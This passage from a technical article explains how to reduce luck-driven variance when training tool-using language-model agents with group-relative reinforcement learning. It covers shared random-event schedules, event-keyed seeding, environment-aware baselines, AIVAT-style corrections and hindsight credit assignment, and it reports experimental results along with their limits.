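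Saved states may also be incomplete. DeltaBox does not restore the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's repository, and a restored program may run with a later clock time and an expired login. These differences affect only the replayed continuations, so they can bias the comparison with the real attempt.

Live services are harder to handle because restoring a container does not undo what the agent did elsewhere. If the agent ordered a product, the order still exists when the alternative continuation begins. Dong, Du and colleagues note that an agent can safely repeat a package download, but undoing a database write requires the service's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues' recovery system, Belayer, guarantees a consistent state only if the sandbox blocks writes to outside systems.

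The resources might also do more good on other tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) applied the allocation formula to benchmarks, with problems in place of attempts and repeated runs in place of gradings. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. In about 80% of cases, a model's five runs on a problem all gave the same result, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Adding problems would have helped more, unless a new problem took far more resources than another run.

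Group-relative training needs at least two attempts per task, so it can't follow this advice fully, but it can give some tasks more attempts than others. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) proposes abandoning a task when its first few attempts all succeed or all fail, and giving the remaining attempts to new tasks. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict each task's success rate and use it to choose how many attempts each task gets, so as to minimise the variance of the update. Both methods rely on recorded rewards, which luck can distort. If the agent always solves a task but the test wrongly fails it half the time, the task looks moderately difficult, and both methods would probably spend extra attempts on it.

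## Giving all attempts in a group the same random events

Repeated gradings and continuations average out luck but require extra computation. Training can instead expose every attempt in a group to the same random events, so their effects largely cancel when the attempts are compared. If the service is down for one attempt, it is down for all eight, so none looks worse merely because it ran at a bad moment.

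This is the method of *common random numbers*, which Kahn and Marshall described for simulations in 1953. It works because of how the variance of a difference behaves:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R_i-R_j)=2\operatorname{Var}(R)-2\operatorname{Cov}(R_i,R_j).$$

If two attempts at a task have separate random events, the covariance between their values of $R$ is zero. If they share a schedule of random events, the covariance equals the part of the variance that the schedule explains. Sakib therefore gets a variance of $2(1-\lambda)\operatorname{Var}(R)$ for the difference in $R$ between the two attempts, where $\lambda$ is the luck share. In the service example, where the luck share is one third, sharing the state of the service cuts this variance from 0.375 to 0.25.

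The group average also becomes a better standard of comparison, because it now reflects the conditions the attempts faced. In a very large group, the numbers would be as follows.

| Service | Group average | Average advantage, careful method | Average advantage, hasty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up (80% of groups) | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| Down (20% of groups) | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Weighting the rows by 0.8 and 0.2 gives +0.15 and −0.15, the true advantages of the two methods. With separate events, the average would be 0.75 in every group, and a hasty attempt that met an outage would get −0.75 instead of the −0.25 it gets with shared events.

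Sharing random numbers adds noise to a comparison if one system does well under the conditions in which the other does badly, as Sharma points out in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025). In Sharma's test, which compared tax policies in a simulated economy, the two policies' results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 across seeds, so sharing helped a lot. For a group of attempts by one policy, the covariance between attempts' results can't be negative, because it is the variance of the policy's expected result across the random events.

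### Writing the luck down in advance

Ng and Jordan (2000) brought the idea to reinforcement learning in *PEGASUS*, a method of searching for a good policy. It needs a simulator that takes its random numbers as an input, so that the next state is a fixed function $g(s,a,p)$ of the state, the action and a number $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Before the search begins, PEGASUS draws $m$ *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state and a list of such numbers, one for each step. It estimates a policy's value by averaging its results over these scenarios. Since every policy faces the same scenarios, the estimate contains no further randomness, and an ordinary optimisation method can maximise it.

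Ng and Jordan used 30 scenarios to teach a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away, while random disturbances shifted the rider's weight. They ran the search ten times and tested each resulting policy on 50 rides. The longest ride covered about 1.07 km. Rides using policies from an earlier method had covered about 7 km before reaching the goal.

The bicycle program used the same scenarios for its whole search, whereas group-relative training of an agent can draw a new schedule for every group and share it only within that group.

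### Matching each draw to an event

The bicycle simulator uses one random number per step, so the fifth number always sets the disturbance at the fifth step. But an agent's fifth call may be a refund in one attempt and a search in another. Giving both attempts the same seed is then not enough to give them the same random events, because an ordinary pseudorandom generator produces its numbers in order, regardless of what they are used for.

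Suppose a call fails if its number is below 0.05, and the seed produces 0.62, 0.03, 0.71 and 0.48. Attempt B makes one extra call at the start.

| Number | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Look up the order: works | Search for the customer: works |
| 0.03 | Issue the refund: fails | Look up the order: fails |
| 0.71 | Retry the refund: works | Retry the lookup: works |
| 0.48 | Send a message: works | Issue the refund: works |

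Both attempts had the same seed, but the refund failed at first in only one of them.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this problem in epidemic simulations. When a simulated person becomes infected, the program draws another random number for the incubation time. If a vaccine prevents that infection, the program skips the draw, and every later event gets a different number. Vaccinating one person can then appear to infect someone they had no contact with. Even a vaccine with no effect can change who falls ill, if checking whether it worked uses a random number. The results with and without the vaccine can become negatively correlated, and then a shared seed is worse than separate ones.

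Their remedy is to calculate each number from the seed and the identity of the event:

$$U_e=g(\text{seed},\text{event}_e).$$

The function $g$ always gives the same number for the same inputs, but it scrambles them so thoroughly that different events get unrelated numbers. An event's number no longer depends on the order of events or on whether other events happen.

Sakib identifies an event by the tool, the resource it acts on, and how many times the agent has already tried. The first try at refunding order 1042 therefore gets the same random number in every attempt in the group, however many calls came before it. The identity leaves out free text, so an agent can't get a new number by rewording the reason for a refund. The same number can still have different consequences in different attempts. For example, an out-of-date reply does no harm if the agent has not yet changed the record it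 is reading.

Buffalo and colleagues argue that no program can automatically decide what counts as the same event, so a person has to. In one of their examples, a patient keeps an appointment at a clinic but sees a different nurse. One could tie the random draw for infection to the appointment or to that patient and nurse, and the two choices answer different questions. For an agent, one could tie a failed refund to the order or to the payment service as a whole.

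Some choices of identity are mistakes. If the identity leaves out the number of tries, a retry gets the same draw as the first call, so a brief fault lasts for the rest of the attempt. If it includes the number of calls made so far, the original problem returns.

The choice of numbering also affects the measured luck share. Sakib's first version of the environment numbered faults by call, and its luck share was only 0.03. The final version numbered them by tool and resource, and its luck shares were above 0.3. Sakib had also added lasting outages and repaired several defects, so the new numbering does not explain the whole rise. Still, attempts have little in common if the same schedule breaks a refund in one and a search in another. A low luck share can mean that random events hardly matter, or that the schedule does not match them properly across attempts.

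Developers can give every attempt the same random events only if they control those events. They can set the faults in a simulator, replay recorded replies or fix a grader's random choices, but they can't make a live website time out at the same point in eight attempts.

### What sharing does to the training update

Sakib shows that a baseline still does not bias the average update when the attempts in a group share events, even though sharing makes their rewards depend on each other. Once the schedule and the other attempts are fixed, a leave-one-out baseline is a constant, and the agent still samples its actions from its policy. The average update is therefore the same with shared and separate events.

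Subtracting the group mean shrinks both average updates by the usual factor of $(G-1)/G$. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks the guarantee that they are equal, because sharing random events changes how the standard deviation varies. In a small example that Sakib calculated exactly, the sizes of the two average updates differed by only about 0.3%.

The variance is less simple. Training multiplies the differences in reward by gradients, and the product can become noisier even while the differences become more precise. Sakib derived the exact condition for a grader that wrongly fails correct work with probability $q$ and makes no other errors. Let $r_i$ be 1 if attempt $i$ really succeeded and 0 otherwise, let $S_i$ be the sum of its gradients, and let $\bar S$ be the average of these sums over the group. Without grading errors, the group's update is

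$$\sum_i v_i,\qquad v_i=\frac{r_i\,(S_i-\bar S)}{G},$$

so each successful attempt contributes one term. Separate grading errors remove terms one at a time, each with probability $q$. A shared error removes all of them at once. The average update is $1-q$ times the clean one in both cases, but the variances, added up over all the model's weights, differ by

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}-\operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}}$$

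$$=q(1-q)\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\Bigl\lVert\sum_i v_i\Bigr\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2\Bigr).$$

Sharing therefore reduces the noise exactly when the squared length of the summed contributions is, on average, smaller than the sum of their squared lengths. This happens when the contributions partly cancel. If all eight attempts are correct, the contributions cancel completely, so a shared error changes nothing, while separate errors create false differences between attempts. If the gradients of different attempts have equal length and are at right angles to each other, sharing reduces the noise in every group with at least two successes.

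Sharing random events increases the noise in the update if the attempts' contributions point the same way. In Sakib's counterexample, an agent makes a single choice between two actions, each with probability 0.5, and only one is right. The group has eight attempts, and the grader fails 10% of correct work. Every successful attempt took the same action, so all the contributions within a group are identical. The sum of four identical contributions has 16 times the squared length of one, while their separate squared lengths add up to only 4 times. When the grader's error is shared, every correct attempt in the group fails, which removes an update that separate errors would only have weakened. Sharing the errors lowers the variance of the difference between two rewards by 9%, from 0.495 to 0.450, but raises the variance of the update 2.2-fold, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

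Developers therefore can't tell from the luck share alone whether sharing random events will help. They also need to know how the gradients of successful attempts relate to each other. Sakib has no such formula for faults that occur during the task, so developers have to measure the variance.

### A trial with a tool-using agent

Sakib tested the method on Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, in a simulated back office. The agent had 13 tools, including ones for looking up customers, changing addresses, issuing refunds and arranging shipments. Each task contained one to three customer requests, and the grader compared the final records with the expected ones.

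During training, faults hit 25% of the tool calls that could have one. These were brief failures, rate limits, outages that lasted for the rest of the attempt, out-of-date replies and cut-off lists. About three quarters of attempts had at least one fault. Training lasted 100 updates, each using 24 tasks with eight attempts per task. Sakib trained three agents with shared fault schedules and three with separate ones, in pairs that saw the same tasks in the same order.

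To measure the luck share, the agent attempted 16 tasks eight times under each of eight schedules. For one task, this gives eight average rewards, one per schedule. Their variance overstates the effect of the schedules, because an average of eight attempts still contains some of the agent's own randomness. The estimate subtracts this part:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}}=s^2_{\text{averages}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{within}}}{8},$$

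where $s^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among attempts under the same schedule.

The luck share rose from 0.33 to 0.38 before training to 0.44 to 0.53 afterwards. Two agents trained without faults had luck shares of 0.54 and 0.63 when they faced the same faults, probably because they made few mistakes of their own but had not practised recovering. Sakib chose the mixture of faults to give luck a noticeable role, so these figures are not estimates for real environments.

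Sakib registered a criterion for faster learning before all but one of the training runs, and disclosed that the exception was a pilot that had already finished. The agent's success rate on validation tasks, averaged over training, had to be at least 0.03 higher with shared schedules, and the difference had to be positive in all three pairs.

| Pair | Average during training, shared | Average during training, separate | Final success, shared | Final success, separate |
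|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.641 | 0.587 | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 3 | 0.626 | 0.567 | 71.0% | 60.8% |
| Mean | 0.629 | 0.592 | 66.8% | 61.8% |

The mean difference during training was 0.037, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to +0.078, but the second pair narrowly missed the requirement. Final success on tasks with faults was higher in all three pairs, but two thirds of that gain came from the third pair, and three pairs give little information about how much training runs vary. Agents trained without faults reached 56.4% on the same test.

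In a second experiment, the tools were unchanged but the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct work. Sharing these errors across a group removed the false contrasts. None of the 3,989 groups with eight correct attempts had mixed grades when errors were shared, compared with 55.8% of such groups when errors were separate, close to the predicted 57%. But learning hardly changed, with an average during training of 0.864 with shared errors and 0.862 with separate ones, so this experiment also missed its criterion.

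There may have been little to gain, because the two agents trained without grading errors averaged 0.878, only 0.016 above the agents with separate errors. Even perfect grading would therefore probably not have met the 0.03 criterion. Differences this small are also hard to measure. When Sakib repeated one run with the same settings and seed on a different type of processor, its average changed from 0.852 to 0.902.

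Sakib calculated updates with shared and with separate events for eight saved versions of the agent from two of the training runs. The clearest result was that, without division by the standard deviation, sharing events cut the variance of the update by 40% to 63% for tool faults and by 21% to 30% for grading errors. The contributions of successful attempts evidently did not align as they do in the counterexample.

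These reductions have no error bars, and the calculation for tool faults reused a limited set of attempts. The reductions also leave out two steps used in training, dividing by the standard deviation and reweighting attempts. With both included, the effect for tool faults ranged from a 63% reduction to a 4% increase. Six of the eight versions came from the shared-schedule run in the second pair, which showed no advantage during training. A less noisy update evidently doesn't guarantee faster learning over 100 updates.

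### What a group loses

The agent learns nothing from a group in which all eight attempts get the same reward. This happens when an outage makes the task impossible and every attempt fails, and it may happen when no serious fault occurs and every attempt succeeds. In the service example, sharing the state of the service across the eight attempts raises the probability of identical rewards from 10% to 29%.

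In Sakib's trial with tool faults, 52% to 54% of groups with shared fault schedules had identical rewards across all attempts, compared with about 13% of groups with separate schedules. The counts imply that roughly 30% of the shared groups succeeded in every attempt and 22% failed in every attempt. Some of the reward differences lost by sharing schedules would only have reflected luck, but Sakib's data are not enough to determine how many.

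The loss matters most to developers who train only on mixed groups, as Dong and colleagues do. At these rates, they would have to sample about 2.1 groups for each one they keep, instead of 1.15. The loss also matters when each task comes up only once, because an outage then wastes the agent's only chance to practise that task.

Sharing also exposes the agent to fewer distinct events. Each update in the trial included 24 schedules with sharing and 192 without. A fault that occurs in 1% of schedules has a 21% chance of appearing in an update with sharing and an 85% chance without it. When the fault does appear in a shared group, though, all eight attempts face it, which allows a direct comparison of their responses.

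Sakib looked for signs of this narrower experience by testing the agents on two types of fault that had not occurred in training. The agents with shared schedules did 2.3 percentage points better, with a 90% interval from −0.4 to +5.2. This is reassuring about those two types, but others might give a different result.

Shared schedules are also a poor way to measure how good an agent is. With a luck share of $\lambda$, the average of $G$ attempts under one schedule is only as precise as the average of

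$$\frac{G}{1+(G-1)\lambda}$$

independent attempts. For eight attempts and a luck share of one third, this is 2.4. Developers who want to know the agent's overall success rate should test it under many schedules.

A compromise is to use several schedules per task and compare only attempts that share one. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar when training image generators, which start from random noise. It generates 24 images for each prompt, six from each of four noise patterns, and can compare images that started from the same pattern. For agents, two schedules with four attempts each would give more variety than one schedule with eight, but each average would be based on four attempts instead of eight. Sakib planned an experiment with such smaller blocks but did not run it.

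Reusing a small set of schedules throughout training is riskier, because the agent can learn those particular schedules. Ng and Jordan constructed an extreme case with infinitely many actions, each of which wins or loses with equal probability. All the actions are equally good, but for any finite set of scenarios, one of them happens to win every time. A search would choose that action and find a perfect score. In their theory, the number of scenarios needed for reliable estimates grows with the complexity of the policies, and a language model can represent very complex policies.

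If a task always used the same schedule, an agent could learn that the first refund fails there and the second works. This is the same problem as the unchanging port number, except that here the developers would have created the regularity by accident. Drawing a new schedule for every group avoids the problem and requires no extra attempts.

### Sharing the agent's own randomness

In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) share the randomness in the agent's own later sampling, which counts as luck when judging an earlier decision. Their agents answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search tool and the grader always return the same output for the same input, so the environment adds no luck.

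Eight attempts that shared *all* this randomness would be identical, so the method changes one decision and keeps the later randomness the same. It builds on *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, which compares a real attempt with an alternative, each continuing with fresh random choices.

To repeat an agent's random choices, we need to store them in a form we can reuse. One way to sample a token with the model's usual probabilities is to add an independent random number, drawn from a *Gumbel distribution*, to each possible token's score and choose the token with the highest total. Surio and colleagues calculate these random numbers from the attempt, the turn, the line and the position within the line.

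1. The agent makes five attempts at each question, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. For some of the turns, it samples an alternative turn with new random numbers and carries it out.
3. It continues from there to the end, using the random numbers of the original attempt for all later turns.
4. The original reward minus the alternative reward becomes extra credit for that turn, on top of the GRPO advantage.

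The method examines a turn more often when the two results are likely to differ and the continuation is short. It then divides the credit by the probability of choosing that turn, which keeps the credit correct on average. If the alternative is identical to the original turn, the credit is zero and no continuation is needed. Including these cases makes the average difference exactly equal to the advantage, whereas always forcing a different action would exaggerate it.

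If the two rewards have equal variance and correlation $\rho$, the variance of their difference is $1-\rho$ times what it would be with independent continuations. Surio and colleagues define $\rho$ slightly more generally and measured an average of 0.57, so the variance fell by more than half.

Sharing random events helps most with decisions that matter little. An unimportant change usually leads to the same later text and the same answer, so the difference is zero instead of a random +1 or −1. Suppose one action changes a failure into a success in 5% of cases and never does the reverse. The first pair with different results then shows which action is better, and 59 pairs have a 95% chance of including one. With independent continuations and a reward variance of 0.1875, identifying the better action as reliably would take about 400 pairs. Real decisions are less clear-cut, because a change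 that usually helps will sometimes do harm.

The table shows the percentage of questions that two sizes of Qwen2.5 answered correctly, averaged over seven sets of questions and three training runs.

| Training method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO with twice as many attempts | 38.1 | 42.7 | 2.0 |
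| Alternatives with fresh randomness | 40.3 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| Alternatives with shared randomness | 42.7 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

The last two rows also differ in how they choose which turns to examine. When Surio and colleagues stopped sharing random events and changed nothing else, the smaller model's score fell from 42.7 to 41.2. Sharing therefore accounts for about 1.5 of the 5.3 points gained over GRPO, and the rest comes from comparing alternatives and choosing the turns well.

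They also checked the credit directly by estimating the true advantages of 1,036 decisions from 128 continuations each. Among decisions that made a real difference, the credit had the wrong sign in 31.8% of cases with GRPO, 21.7% with independent alternatives and 6.9% with shared randomness.

A single seed per attempt also worked much worse here. If the alternative turn is one token longer than the original, every later token gets the wrong random number. With a single seed, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and the score fell to 41.6, not far above the score with no sharing.

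The method needs tools that return the same reply to the same request. Surio and colleagues suggest storing a live search engine's replies during each training step, so that a repeated query gets the same result. This is a simple form of event matching in which the query identifies the event. To handle faults, it would also need to count how many times each query has been repeated, because otherwise a stored timeout would come back on every retry.

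Random tool replies make the credit noisier. In one test, the researchers gave each search result a 0.3 probability of being replaced by another. The correlation dropped to 0.36 and the score to 40.8, which was still higher than the scores for independent alternatives (39.1) and GRPO (36.1).

Longer tasks also weaken the correlation, because small differences accumulate. Raising the limit from four searches to eight lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers did not test tasks with dozens of calls, where accurate credit assignment is most needed. They also did not combine their method with shared faults, although the two should be compatible, since their method holds the agent's sampling constant and sharing faults does the same for the environment's behavior.

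### Simulated users

Developers can settle some features of a simulated customer before the conversation starts. They can give the customer the same goal, facts and persona in all eight attempts, for instance an impatient person who writes short messages and has lost the order number. No attempt then scores better merely because its customer was easier.

The customer's later wording can't be shared in the same way, because it responds to what the agent has written. Developers could calculate the simulator's random numbers from the turn, line and position, as Surio and colleagues do for their agent, but this guarantees little once the conversations differ. Suppose that at every token the simulator's probabilities in two conversations differ by at most $\varepsilon$, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens. By a result in their paper, shared random numbers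 then produce the same message of $L$ tokens with probability at least

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\right)^L.$$

Messages of 50 tokens agree at least 37% of the time if $\varepsilon=0.01$ and at least 0.004% of the time if $\varepsilon=0.1$. But one different message changes the agent's next reply, which changes the customer's next message, and so on.

Sharing the customer's decisions across attempts and letting the wording vary may be more practical. Before the conversation, the developers could randomly decide whether the customer supplies the order number the first time the agent asks for it, and instruct the simulator accordingly. This event, "order number, first request", would have the same outcome in every attempt, however the agent phrased the question. Neither Sakib nor Surio and colleagues trained an agent with a simulated user, so how much this would help is unknown.

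## Baselines that take the environment's behaviour into account

Developers can give every attempt in a group the same random events only if they control those events. If they can only record them, the events can differ between attempts, and the training code can adjust the baseline afterwards. In the service example, the expected reward is 0.75 overall, 0.875 if the service is up and 0.25 if it is down. The table compares the single baseline with one that depends on whether the service is up.

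| Service and result | Probability | Reward minus 0.75 | Reward minus 0.875 (up) or 0.25 (down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, success | 0.70 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Up, failure | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.875 |
| Down, success | 0.05 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Down, failure | 0.15 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

A failure during an outage now counts a third as much against the agent's actions, and a success during an outage counts three times as much in their favour. The average squared advantage falls from 0.1875 to 0.125. This 0.0625 reduction equals the variance that the service explains, so a baseline of this kind removes only the luck share. The average advantages of the careful and hasty methods stay the same, but if a single adjustable number controls the choice between them, the variance of its update falls by 38%.

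### Why the baseline may use hidden information

The baseline can depend on whether the service was up, even though the agent did not know this when it chose its method. We use the baseline only during training, and the proof that it leaves the gradient unbiased does not require the agent to see it. Let $x_t$ be what the agent has seen by step $t$, and $\omega$ the schedule of outside events. The agent's choice depends only on $x_t$, so its probabilities are the same whatever $\omega$ is. Once $x_t$ and $\omega$ are fixed, the baseline $b(x_t,\omega)$ is a constant, and the proof for ordinary baselines applies unchanged.

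This argument comes from *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), which considers environments where an outside process, such as wind or arriving work, affects the results but does not respond to the agent. The key lemma is that the outside events from step $t$ onwards are independent of the action at step $t$, given what the agent has observed. The baseline can therefore use even events that happen after the action, as long as the training code has recorded them by the time of the update.

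The first example is a program that sends each arriving job to one of two servers. If a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, the queues grow and the decision looks bad. Making the baseline depend on the sequence of arrivals cut the variance of the update 50-fold and raised the reward in testing by 33%.

The average reward under the given events is not quite the best possible baseline. Mao and colleagues show that the variance is lowest with

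$$b^*(x,\omega)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\rVert^2\,Q(x,a,\omega)\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\rVert^2\bigr]},$$

which gives more weight to actions with long gradients. If the agent chose the careful method 90% of the time, the average reward with the service up would be 0.975, but the best baseline would be 0.775, because the rare hasty choice has a much longer gradient. They used the plain average anyway, since it is simpler to estimate.

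Even the plain average is hard to learn when it depends on a long sequence of events. A network that read the whole sequence hardly improved on an ordinary baseline, but two other approaches worked. One used ten sequences of events drawn in advance and trained a separate value network for each. The other trained a single network to adapt quickly to any new sequence. The agent made several attempts under the same events, and the network adapted to half of them and supplied baselines for the other half, then did the same with the halves swapped. As with the leave-one-out average, no attempt's reward influenced its own baseline.

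They tested these baselines on two computing tasks and three simulated robots, including one that walks in random wind. On 100 new sequences of events, reward rose by 25% to 33% in the computing tasks, and by anywhere from 25% to a factor of three in the robot tasks. On both computing tasks, the trained programs did worse than hand-written rules when they used an ordinary baseline, but better than the rules when they used the new ones. The adaptive network eventually beat the ten separate networks, which were trained on far fewer sequences.

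Both successful approaches repeat the same events several times. For a language-model agent, this amounts to running a group of attempts on a shared schedule of events, where the average of the other seven attempts already serves as the baseline without any network. A method that works when events differ between attempts and can't be repeated would save developers the most trouble, but Mao and colleagues left that case for future work.

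### Events that the agent influences

The proof fails if the agent's action affects the recorded event. In the earlier example, the agent either loads a large file all at once, with a 50% risk of a crash and an average reward of 0.40, or reads it in pieces, with a 2% risk and an average reward of 0.59.

If the baseline depends on whether the container crashed, it is 0 for crashed attempts and 0.67 for the others, which has the same effect as discarding the crashed attempts. Loading everything at once then gets an average advantage of +0.07 and reading in pieces gets −0.07, although their true advantages are −0.09 and +0.09. Because 96% of crashes follow an attempt to load everything, a crash is strong evidence about which action the agent took, and subtracting the average for crashed attempts hides the harm that loading everything does.

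A fault log can mislead in the same way even if every call is equally likely to fail. The log contains only the faults that the agent's actual calls met, whereas a schedule specifies what would happen to any call the agent might make. Agents that make more calls tend to meet more faults, so a baseline that falls with the number of logged faults partly offsets the disadvantage of methods that need many calls.

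Whether a baseline should account for a fault also depends on when the fault occurred. The baseline for step 51 can include a fault at step 50, because the fault has already happened and the agent's next action cannot change it. The baseline for step 10 should leave that fault out, since the agent may have chosen the approach that led to the failed call at that step. GRPO uses one baseline for the whole attempt, so it cannot include the fault only for the steps that follow it.

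### Correcting for each event after the action

Poker researchers deal with this problem by correcting the result after each chance event, using probabilities that already take the preceding actions into account. The estimator AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues built to evaluate players, needs a function $u$ that guesses the value of the game after each possible event. In its simplest form, the correction for an event $o$ is

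$$c(o)=\mathbb{E}_{o'}[u(o')]-u(o),$$

the average over everything that could have happened minus the guess for what did. Like the card correction of Zinkevich and colleagues, it introduces no bias even if the guesses are poor, provided that the average uses the right probabilities.

In the file example, loading everything has a value of 0 after a crash and 0.80 otherwise, with an average of 0.40. The correction is +0.40 after a crash and −0.40 without one. For reading in pieces, it is +0.588 and −0.012. The corrections average to zero within each method, so the average rewards stay at 0.40 and 0.59 and training favours the right method. The correction is the luck term of the return decomposition with its sign reversed. Subtracting luck this way is valid even if the agent influenced the event.

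A correction made after the agent acts can also remove luck that a schedule-dependent baseline doesn't. In the port-guessing task with a new port for each attempt, knowing the port doesn't improve the baseline if the agent guesses at random. But a correction after the guess brings every attempt's reward to 0.25, which removes all the variance.

Opponents cannot see a player's private cards, so they would have acted the same way if the player had held different ones. AIVAT also uses this to score each observed hand as an average over all the private cards the player might have held, weighted by their likelihood. If the value guesses were perfect and every player's strategy were known, the estimate in a suitably structured game would be the same after every hand.

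Burch and colleagues wanted this for a practical reason. The program Claudico lost to professional players by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin, yet after 80,000 hands over seven days the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. AIVAT's tenfold saving in hands would have made the result clearly significant. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports a similar saving in a million games of self-play, where AIVAT lowered the standard deviation by 68%, which cuts the number of hands needed to about a tenth. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers also used AIVAT to evaluate the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

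Developers who inject faults into a simulated environment know the exact probabilities. They have to estimate the probabilities of real faults, and an error can change what the agent learns. If they estimated that loading the whole file caused a crash only 20% of the time, the corrected average reward for loading it whole would be 0.64 instead of 0.40, and training would favour that over reading it in pieces. A baseline that depends only on outside events is safer because errors in it add noise but don't change the average update.

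### When nobody recorded the events

Often there is no record that a service was degraded, but slow and cut-off replies throughout the attempt show that it was. Mesnard and colleagues illustrate the idea with a girl, Alice, who joins a soccer game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because another player, Megan, is very good. Alice could not have known this beforehand, so an ordinary baseline is set at an even chance of winning, and her mistakes get credit for the victory. Megan's skill is obvious by the end of the game. A baseline that includes it would be close to the actual result, so Alice's actions would get almost no credit. Including it is valid because Alice's actions did not affect how good Megan was.

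Their method, *counterfactual credit assignment*, learns what to include. One network reads the finished attempt, including everything after step $t$, and produces a summary $\Phi_t$. A second network predicts the reward from $x_t$ and $\Phi_t$, and its prediction is the baseline. A third network tries to guess the agent's action from the same inputs. If it can guess better than the policy's own probabilities allow, the summary contains information about the action, and training penalises the first network by

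$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_t)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x_t)}{P(a\mid x_t,\Phi_t)}.$$

This penalty is zero only if the summary carries no information about the action. In that case the average update is unchanged, and the average squared advantage is no larger than with an ordinary value baseline.

Without the penalty, the easiest way to predict the reward is to copy it. If $\Phi_t$ contains the final result, the baseline equals the reward, every advantage is zero, and the agent learns nothing. This amounts to attributing the whole reward to chance, which Mesnard and colleagues compare to learned helplessness.

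The paper's first experiment shows that even a partial leak of information about the action does some damage. The agent sees a number between −10 and 10 and should choose the same number. The reward falls with the square of the error and also contains random noise. The agent then receives feedback that mixes the correct number, its own choice and the noise. Ordinary training got much worse as the noise increased, while counterfactual credit assignment hardly changed. But with very little noise, counterfactual credit assignment did worse than ordinary training, because the summary still contained some information about the action and the baseline therefore counted part of a deserved reward as chance. Reducing the weight of the penalty made performance much worse.

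The second experiment is closer to an agent's task, because an early action matters only at the end. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and earns a reward of 1 in the third if it has the key to open the door. In the noisy version, the apples in an attempt are all worth 1 or all worth 10, so they bring in 10 or 100 in total, while the door adds only 1. An ordinary method with a value network needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time. Counterfactual credit assignment learned to open it quickly and consistently. When the apples had a fixed value, both methods solved the task.

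Applying this to language models would be harder. The third network would have to estimate how likely a long piece of text was. An agent's later messages also often refer to what it did earlier, so removing all information about the action from the summary would probably remove much of the useful information about the environment too.

### Hindsight credit assignment

It is also possible to let the summary reveal something about the action and correct for it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that the average update stays right if one multiplies the baseline by

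$$\frac{\pi(a\mid x_t)}{P(a\mid x_t,\Phi_t)},$$

provided that the summary never completely rules out an action the agent might have taken.

We can check this in the service example with the worst possible summary, the final reward. The agent chooses each method half the time, but 60% of successes come from the careful method and 40% from the hasty one. The corrected baseline for a success is therefore $0.5/0.6=0.83$ with the careful method and $0.5/0.4=1.25$ with the hasty one. This gives successes an advantage of +0.17 with the careful method and −0.25 with the hasty one, while all failures have an advantage of 0. Since the methods succeed with probability 0.9 and 0.6, their average advantages are +0.15 and −0.15, which are the correct values.

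The correction has restored the signal, but only because we supplied the answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a\mid x,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid x,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid x)},$$

which for the careful method is $0.6/0.5=0.9/0.75=1.2$. Anyone who knows this ratio already knows how much better than average the action is. Estimating it is the central problem of *hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, and two recent methods for language-model agents do so in different ways.

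The first is HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026). After a successful attempt, the training code adds the final state to the prompt and scores each action by the probability the model now assigns it. It divides each score by the attempt's average, limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then normalises the product and adds it to GRPO's advantage. Scoring existing text is fast, so this step takes only about 8.3% of training time.

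With a 7-billion-parameter model and three training runs, HCAPO solved 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Tan and colleagues took the comparison figures from earlier papers and followed the same settings. GiGPO, another step-level method, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. Its differences from HCAPO are well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that hindsight beats other kinds of step-level credit is weak.

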